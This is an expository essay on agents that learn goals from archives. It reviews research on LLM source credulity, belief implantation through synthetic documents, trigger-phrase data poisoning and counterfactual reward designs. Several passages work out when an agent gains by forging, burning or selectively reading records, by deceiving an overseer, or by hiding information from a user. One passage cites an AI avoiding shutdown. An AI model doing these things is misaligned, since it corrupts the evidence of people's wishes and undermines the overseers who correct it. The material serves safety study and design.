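In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison with Bayes' rule. They gave small language models four-option exam questions and added a hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much it changed the odds of the option it named.

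In one experiment the prompt stated how often the source was right. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should multiply the odds of the option it names by:

r / [(1 − r) / 3] = 3r / (1 − r)

At 25% accuracy the factor is 1, so the hint should have no effect, like the gazette under full Bayesian updating. Below 25%, the hint should lower the probability of the option it names. But both models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the named option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero.

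The models responded to a hint's stated accuracy, but far too weakly. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should make the factor by which the hint multiplies the odds 361 times larger. The average shifts that Guo and colleagues measured correspond to making it about 4.3 times larger for Qwen and 1.5 times larger for Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds by a factor of about 1.6, compared with at least 7 for a hint from the user's dog.

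Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use evidence against an answer when it was stated outright. But they failed to infer that an option was wrong when a source that is always wrong suggested it. Some of the shift toward the malicious actor's suggestion may be obedience rather than a change of belief, because the models sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction in their written reasoning. The models are also very small by current standards, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

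Larger models have a similar weakness. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, they asked the model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who held some opinion in 1973, then told it that a named news outlet had given a figure, and asked again. The outlet's figure was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and the 132 outlets ranged from reliable to unreliable.

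A model that took reliability into account would change its answer more when the outlet was more reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared pairs of trials that differed in the outlet's reliability, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51% or 52% of the time. The models responded slightly more to an outlet's popularity. Larger and newer models were better at telling helpful figures from harmful ones, but no better at weighing outlets.

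Part of the problem is that the models did not use the information they had about the outlets' reliability. When prompted to rate each outlet first, they gave ratings that correlated with the outlets' actual scores at 0.41, and the size of their updates correlated with those ratings at 0.46. A designer could therefore get some improvement by requesting ratings first, but the size of the updates still correlated only weakly with the outlets' actual reliability, at 0.09.

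The newer models' improvement may not help much with an archive. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when shown a false figure, but it could do that only if it had already learned the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used outside information best on the subjects they had already learned most about. A model that has to learn from a box of letters what some people wanted in 1950 may have nothing else to check the letters against.

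Telling a model to disregard a source does not reliably work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two sources after being told to ignore the untrustworthy one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was an unknown outlet, the unknown outlet still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Training on fabricated documents

When developers train a model on a document, they adjust it so that the document's words become more likely. The usual procedure does this regardless of who wrote the document or why. Synthetic document finetuning exploits this by having one model write many documents as if a false claim were true, then training another model on them. Researchers use it to study what models believe and to create models to test in safety experiments.

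In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They used 24 false claims, from a plausible piece of recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity, and in most cases trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each. They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

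One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Because a model that had only memorised a sentence might repeat the figure when asked about cakes, Slocum and colleagues asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The false temperature affected those answers too. The trained models mostly kept their beliefs when another model argued against those beliefs for four turns. Telling the trained models that they had just been trained on something false, and should answer from first principles, lowered belief only slightly.

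A model that only read the false claim in its prompt also used it in related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt, aiming for deeper belief. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated objections the model still abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The damage from a forged letter in an archive is therefore probably easier to undo if the model has only read the letter in a prompt than if it has been trained on many documents about it.

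Plausible claims held up much better than claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In a separate test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained a detector to separate false claims from true ones using the model's internal activity. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed three of the five invented events set before the model's original training data ended and all of those set after. A forged letter about a committee's wishes in 1950 would probably resemble the plausible claims, since little else in a model's training would contradict it.

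In these experiments, belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents strengthened belief in the least plausible claims. The trained models needed far more documents than the naive agent, which became 90% sure of E after a single letter. They also differed from a Bayesian agent, which would give almost no extra weight to the ten-thousandth document if it knew that all of them came from one forger.

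### Documents labelled as forgeries

Suppose an archivist discovers a forged letter, writes a warning across the top and leaves it in the box. An agent that uses full Bayesian updating would read the warning and ignore the letter. Slocum and colleagues added a similar warning to every training document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the warning also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the rest.

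The models could understand the notices, and when asked, they easily identified the documents as untrustworthy. But this judgment did not control what they learned during training. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible also had no strong effect.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem in documents that flagged a claim as false. Models trained on these documents came to believe the claim. According to a press article about the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted despite repeated denials, and even when the documents were presented as fiction or as the work of a debunked conspiracy website. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. Naming the real winner reduced belief more than a bare denial did,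 but with such corrections belief still averaged 39.9% across six false claims.

A warning can work if it changes what the model is trained to do. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true, the model did not treat the claim as true once they removed the instructions. But a designer who finds a forgery in an archive would do better to exclude it from the training data than to rely on a warning.

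There is some dispute about what counts as belief in these experiments. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) trained models to give answers they had initially rejected. Afterwards the models stated the wrong answers, but in multiple-choice tests they still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones. Presenting the same false fact as part of a coherent story produced deeper belief than instructing the model to assert it. Anyone checking whether a forgery has misled a model should therefore use more than one kind of question.

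Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that the more strongly a model disbelieved its training answers, the more it misbehaved on other subjects. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Forged records could therefore make a model misbehave on other subjects even if it didn't believe them.

### How many documents it takes

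*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large amount of genuine text, like the millions of pages an archive might contain, keeps a few forgeries from affecting a model. The researchers hid harmful documents in ordinary training data, a practice known as data poisoning, and trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

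The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. It failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

This does not show that 250 forged letters could change a model's beliefs about the past, because Souly and colleagues measured a response to a trigger phrase, not belief in a fact. The trigger phrase never appears in clean text, so adding more clean text provides no evidence against the response. A forged letter, however, might contradict many genuine ones.

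An archive could resemble either case. If thousands of letters discuss a town's views on a new railway, a few forgeries would have to outweigh the genuine ones. But if almost nobody wrote down what the town thought about a topic, even a large archive may offer little protection against forgeries about it. Further training on clean text did gradually weaken a related attack, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German.

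### Models trained only on old text

A designer could train a new model only on text written up to the reference date, instead of asking a modern model to interpret an archive. Historians and computer scientists have built several such models to study past language and attitudes without hindsight. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one, TypewriterLM, trained on English text from 1700 to 1913.

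The model learned mostly from people whose books Harvard's library kept, which supplied 97.7% of the text. Parliamentary debates supplied 0.36%, and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supplied 0.07%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the collection centres on the United States and Britain and does not cover other English-speaking regions or sources in other languages.

The dates of the text are also a problem for anyone who wants the outlook of a particular year. Most of it comes from the nineteenth century, so the model blends several generations' views with those of people alive in 1913. Its makers describe it as reflecting only "one possible 1913 worldview".

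Text written after a model's cutoff date can also leak into its training data. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM and four similar models about historical events before and after their cutoff dates. The table gives the percentage of events each model described correctly. The first figure in each pair counts only the correct descriptions that also gave the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
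| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

These leakage rates are low, but they are hard to interpret because the models also recall little from before their cutoffs. A model that can describe only a fifth of the events it was supposed to learn about would probably fail to describe many leaked ones too. Talkie-1930, the most capable of the five, could name the American president of 1936.

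Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library had dated these by the year each series began, so later volumes got past the filter. Nobody had forged anything, but a designer would still have needed proof of each volume's date to keep the later ones out.

They also warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in without their tests detecting it. A tester can check an event's date, but a slightly modern attitude to marriage or punishment may not stand out. Leaked values would be more serious than leaked events for an agent meant to serve past people's values.

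Modern values could enter when the makers teach the model to answer questions. To limit this, Luo and colleagues took the answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. But a modern language model still helped choose which answers to keep, and another wrote the first thousand questions. Choosing among genuine passages can alone shift the result. The naive agent shifted its result this way when it read the gazette instead of the letter.

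### Learning from a forgery and writing one

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the documents and the models only learned from them. The experiments with synthetic documents show that fabricated records can change what a model believes, but they do not test whether a model would fabricate records to change its own goal.

The naive agent had a reason to forge because its planning used knowledge that its learning left out. The models that recognised a warning but learned the false claim anyway had a similar gap in their learning. To exploit this gap, a model would also have to foresee how a document would affect its later training, be able to add the document to the training data, and prefer the goal it expected to result. A model could be easy to mislead without meeting any of these conditions.

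Armstrong and colleagues trained a small grid-world agent that is closer to the second claim, but it was a simple program. It could choose whom to ask but could not forge an answer.

A direct test could let a model add documents to an archive that would later determine its goal. In one version the two possible goals would be worth 10 and 4, as in the archive example, and in the other both would be worth 10. An agent that forges to get an easier goal should do so only in the first version. If a model forged equally often in both, the forging would need another explanation, such as a habit of filling gaps in the documents it receives.

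## Counterfactual definitions and sealed records

The naive agent forges, selects and burns records because its actions change what the naive rule returns. Designers who cannot replace that rule with full Bayesian updating can still remove the agent's influence over the result. They pick a default policy and define the agent's correct goal as whatever the rule would have returned if the agent had followed that policy. The agent may depart from the default policy, but doing so doesn't change its correct goal.

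Armstrong and colleagues define the reward for their third envelope counterfactually, as the one people would have written in an hour's time if they had never switched the agent on. The agent learns nothing about what they would have written from a message it writes itself.

### The construction

Take any learning process ρ and a default policy π₀. Armstrong and colleagues define a value map for each environment μ:

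P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π₀, μ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ)

For each environment μ, the formula applies the original learning process to every complete history that the default policy could produce there, and averages the results. The agent then averages this map over its posterior for the environments. The map does not depend on the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable however badly the old one behaved.

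In the archive, let the original process be the naive rule and let the default policy be to open the drawer and read the letter. The rule would have given E a probability of 0.9 if the letter names E and 0.1 if it names H. Suppose the agent throws the letter away unread and forges one that names E. It still doesn't know what the original letter named, so its probability for E is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Forging is worth 5 − 1 = 4, less than the 6.3 from reading honestly.

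Burning the letter doesn't help either. Once the trusted clerk has reported that the letter names H, the agent knows what it would have read under the default policy, so it gives H a probability of 0.9 whether or not the letter survives.

Full Bayesian updating produced the same values only because the naive rule happened to use the letter's true accuracy. The counterfactual construction stops the agent from influencing the rule's answer, but it doesn't improve that answer. If the letter were really 60% accurate, the counterfactual agent would still assign 0.9 to the goal the letter named, and the people would get 4.2 instead of 5.

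The choice of default policy matters a great deal. Doing nothing is a natural choice for an envelope that people will fill in by themselves. In the archive it would be useless, because the naive rule would never have seen a letter and would have returned 0.5 in every environment. A default of reading the gazette would tie the agent to an official line, at 4.4 to the people. (When Carroll and colleagues define influence over living people, they too compare each policy with one of doing nothing, because people's values would change somewhat anyway.)

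A default policy can be good even if nobody would want the agent to follow it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and judging by looks is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 point of reward for each ID it checks. A human also checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point for it. At the bar, the robot earns 1 point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one. Its best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for judging by looks.

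Armstrong and O'Rourke instead make the bar reward depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults. It never has to follow the default policy of always checking IDs, which would have earned −1 per visitor.

They warn that this method doesn't suit designers who want people to keep actual control over the agent. A similar problem can arise in an archive. Suppose the designers discover that somebody forged the letter years before the agent existed. The agent may fully accept that the letter is forged and still pursue the goal named in it, because the naive rule would have returned that goal under the default policy.

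### What the agent has to estimate

The agent needs to know what would have happened under a policy that it may not be following. This is fairly easy for the archive, because the people in the past have already written the letter and the agent only has to work out what it names. The third envelope is harder, because the agent has to predict how people would have behaved for an hour if nobody had switched the agent on.

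Such predictions get harder the further the imagined course of events departs from the real one. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) study how to infer what would have followed from different actions, given what actually happened. As the two paths diverge, the observed one may stop providing any information about the imagined one, leaving only a general forecast of what the other actions tend to lead to. Kazemi and colleagues build models restricted to paths where the observations still affect the prediction. This limits which policies one can consider, but in their experiments they still found optimal or near-optimal policies.

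The answer can also depend on how a modeller describes chance, since Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their definition depends on the specific world model. Suppose the child's mother decides only when the child asks. If the model treats her answer as a coin toss at that moment, the starting state contains nothing for the child to learn, and in their version of the formula each career keeps a probability of 1/2, even if the child follows the default policy and hears her say "doctor". If the modeller instead draws her answer at random in advance and includes it in the starting state, the same conversation settles which career is right. A letter that already exists avoids this difficulty, which is one advantage of a target in the past.

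### The gridworld experiments

The simulated child that walked to its mother before collecting the money came from experiments in which Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one. The four-by-three grid has the money to the north of the start, the mother two steps east, the father one step west and a stethoscope one step south. Reaching the money scores 10 under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor goal, and each step subtracts 0.1. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall or has taken ten steps.

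The standard agent gives each goal a probability of 1/2 until it asks a parent, and the first answer it hears settles its goal. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking east three times, which would take it to its mother and then into the wall. Its correct goal is therefore whatever its mother would say.

Both agents learned by Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation and revises it after each attempt. A situation here was one of twelve positions combined with one of three states of belief: certain of banking, certain of medicine, or evenly split. The exploration rate was 0.1, so the agents occasionally tried actions at random. Armstrong and colleagues ran the learning 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results. The table gives the value of the best policy in each case:

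| What the parents will say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's goal | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes its pointless trip to the mother, while the counterfactual agent already knows what she would say and goes straight to the money.

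In the second case, either parent would tell the standard agent to become a doctor, which is worth little. The agent therefore avoids both parents and goes straight for the money while its goal is still evenly split. It values this plan at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but under the mother's goal it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the step. The counterfactual agent picks up the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

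In the third case, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. If he agrees with the mother, the agent scores 9.7 for banking or 0.7 for medicine. If he disagrees with her, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its average score is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother because it can't infer her answer from the father's, and it averages 5.0.

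When the parents are sure to agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's, and both agents ask him.

These scores treat the mother's answer as correct by definition. Nothing about the grid makes her a better judge of careers than the father. If the default policy had led to him instead, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third case would also have been its true score. The experiments are good evidence that the two kinds of agent behave differently, and that a steerable agent can score well by its own estimate while failing by the designers' standard. But the designers have to supply that standard through the default policy. They also supplied the rules for updating each agent's beliefs, so neither agent had to work out what its mother would have said.

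### Correcting the average

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable. It adjusts the reward functions after each action so that the agent's expected goal stays the same whatever the agent does.

For example, suppose one action makes reward function R certain, while another lets a fair coin choose between R and R′. If the first action is the default, the expected goal should always be R. The second action leads to ½R + ½R′ on average, so the repair adds the difference, ½R − ½R′, to each result:

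| Coin | Original goal | Repaired goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | R | 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ |
| Tails | R′ | 1/2 R + 1/2 R′ |

The repaired goals average to R, as they should. But the first one isn't a mixture of R and R′, and it penalises success as measured by R′, much like the strange value map for the child whose parents agree.

In the gazette example, reading the gazette under the naive rule gives E an average weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the default is to read the letter, the average should be 0.5, so the repair subtracts 0.24 from the weight on E and adds 0.24 to the weight on H. After an issue that names E, the weights on E and H are 0.66 and 0.34. After one that names H, they are −0.14 and 1.14, so the agent has a reason to avoid achieving E.

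It would value the gazette at 0.8 × 6.6 + 0.2 × 4.56 = 6.19, just below the 6.3 for the letter. If the letter were in another building and having to fetch it reduced its value by 0.2, the agent would read the gazette, and the people would get 4.4. The counterfactual agent values the gazette at only 5, because an official line carries no information about the letter. The algebraic repair fixes the average but leaves the agent as indifferent to the truth as before, so I would prefer the counterfactual repair wherever the agent can estimate what it needs.

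### Designs from causal diagrams

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) arrive at a counterfactual design in a different way. They draw causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else.

An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a causal diagram has a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from the thing to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible motive for influencing it is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out a motive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

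Under full Bayesian updating, the letter in the archive affects the reward only through what the agent decides after reading it. The agent might want to clean a stained page, but it has no reason to alter the words to change its goal. The naive rule adds a second path from the letter to the goal to the reward, which doesn't pass through any later decision.

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs on a grid where a user wants a robot to bring diamonds to a goal area. The robot's reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, but visiting the user corrects it. The robot can also step on two tiles that switch the scores for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

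| Design | Best behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Set both scores to +1 and collect everything |
| Score plans by the current reward function, and plan for later changes to it | Avoid the user and the tiles, and gather rocks |
| Score plans by the current reward function, and ignore later changes to it | Leave the tiles alone, don't avoid the user, and gather diamonds |
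| Direct learning: treat the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants | Visit the user as soon as possible, then gather diamonds |
| Counterfactual: use the reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Predict the user's correction and gather diamonds |

The second design protects its goal from accidental changes, but it also stops the user from changing it. The third lets the user change the goal at any time, so it doesn't suit designers who want a goal that nobody can change.

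The last two designs are both uninfluenceable. Direct learning is the same as full Bayesian updating, and its weak point is again the bridging law between evidence and goals, which the designers have to supply. The usual law, that people act more or less rationally, doesn't describe evidence that the agent has tampered with. Everitt and colleagues argue that the counterfactual design avoids this problem because an agent can learn how people update a reward function by watching them do it. In the archive, I think this mostly moves the difficulty, since the designers still had to put the 90% figure into the naive rule.

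Either design may ignore a genuine correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will alter its learning process. The agent then has no motive to stop people from making such changes.

They treat deception of the agent's sensors as a separate problem. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. One remedy is to base the reward on what the car believes about its position instead of the GPS reading, because a car that exploited the bug would know it hadn't arrived. This works only if the reward function interprets the car's beliefs correctly.

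Designers who must use a naive learner might also try to screen the agent's plans. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, propose permitting a policy only if the agent expects it to leave the learner's beliefs unchanged on average. Forging an E letter fails this test because it moves the probability of E from 0.5 to 0.9, and reading the gazette fails because it moves that probability to 0.74. But suppose the clerk has already told the agent that the letter names H. The test then forbids reading the letter, which would move the naive learner's probability of E from 0.5 to 0.1, but allows burning it, which would leave the probability at 0.5. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the comparison becomes unreliable when the agent can predict what the learner is about to learn.

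### Copies, hashes and timestamps

All these designs assume that the agent's software keeps working as written. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a general agent's rewards is part of the environment in which the agent acts. So are the computer that holds its learning process and the archive. Designers can put some of this out of the agent's reach, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents.

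The simplest protection is for the designers to copy the archive before the agent starts and keep the copy out of its reach. The copy shows what the archive contained on that day, provided its custodian is honest and competent. It also lets the designers restore a letter the agent has burned. Keeping independent records in several places helps too. Everitt and Hutter report that a learner with rich enough data from separate situations can work out the true values even if some of the data is corrupt, because it can check one source against another.

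A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the designers publish the hash of each scanned letter before the agent starts, anyone can later check whether a scan has changed. The hash cannot be used to restore the original scan or to detect changes to the paper letter.

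A large archive can publish one hash that covers all its files. Slides from the software conference FOSDEM illustrate the usual method, a Merkle tree. With four documents, a program hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then joins those two results and hashes them to get a single top hash. A change to any document changes the top hash. To check one document against the top hash, a reader needs only that document and the hashes it is combined with at each level, which is two hashes for an archive of four documents and about thirty for a billion.

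A timestamp ties a hash to a date. According to 34C3 Wiki's *OpenTimestamps* (2017), it proves that a message existed before some point in time. An authority can issue a timestamp by signing the hash and the date. These signatures depend on certificates that typically expire after one to three years, so an archive has to keep renewing them, according to the vendor OriginStamp's *Blockchain Timestamping Guide*. OpenTimestamps, a system that the developer Peter Todd proposed, instead records a top hash in Bitcoin's public ledger, where altering it later would be extremely expensive.

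Suppose the agent forges a letter dated 1950 and timestamps the scan tomorrow. The timestamp proves only that the scan existed by tomorrow. If a file's timestamp is older than the agent, this agent did not forge the file, though somebody else may have. Designers could have timestamped all the records on the reference date itself if that date were last January, but for 1950 they can only show that the records are older than the agent.

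A timestamp doesn't show that a letter is true, that its author meant it, or that it is the only one of its kind. A person who wanted to mislead a future agent could timestamp two forged letters, one naming E and one naming H, and later produce whichever was convenient. Todd accepts that timestamps prove only limited things, and says that schemes to prove uniqueness take much more engineering.

Sealed records may also be incomplete. A sealed catalogue can reveal that a listed letter is missing, but not that somebody removed a letter before sealing the catalogue. And if a learner trusted only timestamped records, the naive agent could discredit an H letter by deleting the file that proves its age.

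These protections therefore stop some of the naive agent's moves and not others. In the table below, the hash list makes the learner ignore any letter that doesn't match, and with sealed copies the learner reads only the copies. The numbers are values by the agent's own estimate:

| Move | No protection | Hash list | Sealed copies | Counterfactual rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forge an E letter (honest reading: 6.3) | 8 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
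| Read the gazette instead of the letter (honest reading: 6.3) | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 5 |
| Burn the letter after the clerk reports H (honest reading: 3.6) | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Neither physical measure affects the gazette, because every issue is genuine. To stop the agent from choosing its evidence, the designers have to decide in advance which records count. They do this by setting the default policy in the counterfactual rule.

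Opening sealed copies may be slow or expensive, but a result from Armstrong and O'Rourke suggests a way to do it rarely. They prove that if an agent can't affect the probability of an event, and its reward is constant whenever that event happens, it behaves as if the event were impossible. Suppose a custodian compares the drawer with the sealed copy one time in a hundred and restores the original if it is missing. The naive agent would still forge, because forging is worth 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 5.3 = 7.97. But if the designers make its reward constant whenever the custodian doesn't check, only the cases with a check affect its choice. In those cases forging is worth 5.3 and honest reading 6.3, so it leaves the letter alone. The agent must have no way to influence whether the custodian checks, and it must never learn that a check didn't happen, because from then on it would gain nothing by pursuing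 either goal.

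## Reasons to tamper that remain

An agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable cannot give itself an easier goal by changing the records, but it may still have other reasons to change them. A letter, for example, takes up space, other people can read it, and the person who wrote it may have cared what happened to it.

### Needing the space

Suppose the agent uses full Bayesian updating, so reading the letter is worth 1.3 to it. The letter is in a vault that takes a month to open, but the agent could demolish the vault tomorrow and put a machine in its place. If the machine is worth 2 under either goal, demolishing the vault and pursuing E is worth 5 + 2 = 7, compared with 6.3 for waiting and reading. The agent will destroy the letter unread whenever the space or the materials are worth more than 1.3. If it has time to read the letter first, it will read it and then demolish the vault,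 for a total of 8.3.

A larger archive would not be much safer. An agent certain of the people's goal would get 7 on average, so no archive can be worth more than 2 to it. The first letter provides 1.3 of that, and a second, independent and equally accurate letter adds only 0.27. All the letters after the first can add at most 0.7 together. As evidence, another letter matters to the agent only if it might change which goal the agent pursues.

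This agent would burn an unread E letter as readily as an unread H letter, but the naive agent burned only letters it expected to name H. An auditor with copies of the letters could tell the two agents apart by checking what the missing letters named. Designers could add a penalty for destroying records, but the agent would then serve something besides the past people's values.

### An overseer who goes by the letter

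Suppose the agent hasn't read the letter but has talked to a friend of the person who wrote it, and is now 90% sure that the people wanted E. An overseer who cannot check this conversation goes by the letter alone. He lets the agent pursue E if the letter names E, and makes it pursue H otherwise.

| Action | Value if the people wanted E | Value if the people wanted H | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
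| Leave the letter alone | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 8.46 |
| Replace it with a forged E letter | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Forging is worthwhile if the agent loses less than 0.54 in value by doing it. The agent deceives the overseer to benefit the people they both serve. It has not changed its goal, because its own probability for E is 0.9 before and after the forgery.

The agent's motive to forge the letter depends on how confident it is in E. If it gives E probability p, leaving the letter alone is worth 3.6 + 5.4p and a free forgery is worth 10p, so forging is better only when p is above about 78%. But the agent's confidence may be misplaced. If the friend made up the story and the two goals are really equally likely, the forgery leaves the people with 5 instead of 6.3. The overseer's rule protects them from this mistake, but an agent that has made it has the same motive to forge as one that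 hasn't.

The risk of detection can deter the agent. Suppose that whenever the overseer detects a forgery, he imposes H, which the agent estimates is worth only 0.4. If forging has no other downside, the agent then gains from it only if the chance of detection is below about 6%.

This deterrent fails if the agent can read the letter before the overseer does. If the letter names E, the agent has no need to forge. If it names H, the letter and the friend's story cancel out, and the agent's probability for E falls to 0.5. Obeying the letter is then worth 2 and a successful forgery is worth 5, so the agent would sacrifice up to 3 to forge it. Detection no longer deters the agent, because the overseer would impose H anyway. The designers could punish forgery more heavily or let the overseer read the letter first.

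The agent would have no reason to forge if the overseer believed its account of the conversation. After an H letter, he would also give E a probability of 0.5, and pursuing E would still be the better choice.

### What a loyal assistant might hide

Emmons and colleagues study this kind of conflict in assistance games where the human and the assistant may each see things the other can't. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a more informative signal. One signal is less informative than a second if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing the facts, for example by blotting out words at random. A free forgery that always names E counts as interference, because anyone could ignore the original letter and write "E". Demolishing the vault doesn't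 count, because it changes the world in other ways.

One of the assistants that Emmons and colleagues describe hides the versions of a program that won't work on the user's machine. If the user knows that the assistant does this, she can read the shortened list as a recommendation, which the full list would not give her. They therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. The overseer could read a forged letter in a similar way, but only if he knew that the agent forges whenever it is confident and stopped taking letters at face value.

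A free channel for messages removes the assistant's need to hide things, but Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice. Reading messages takes people time and effort, and people and assistants may misunderstand each other. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) presents a model in which an AI with private information sometimes avoids being switched off, even though it is assisting a perfectly rational human. More communication never lowers their expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the AI defer to the human less. An old system that can leave its successor only a short note may therefore still have reasons to forge.

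An assistant may also interfere to find out what somebody wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses between two computers in a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics processors. To learn which kind she prefers, it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. She could reveal her preference without this trick by using her choice as a code, but only if they had already agreed on the code. If they can message each other, the assistant doesn't need the trick. An agent cannot test dead people this way, but it could show a historian a doctored letter to see how she interprets it.

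The assistant may also hide information because people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4, chooses it about 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the better setting is worth only 1, and her average falls to 3.86. The assistant therefore shows her only the summary. The difference is small, and it depends on a particular model of human error that Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

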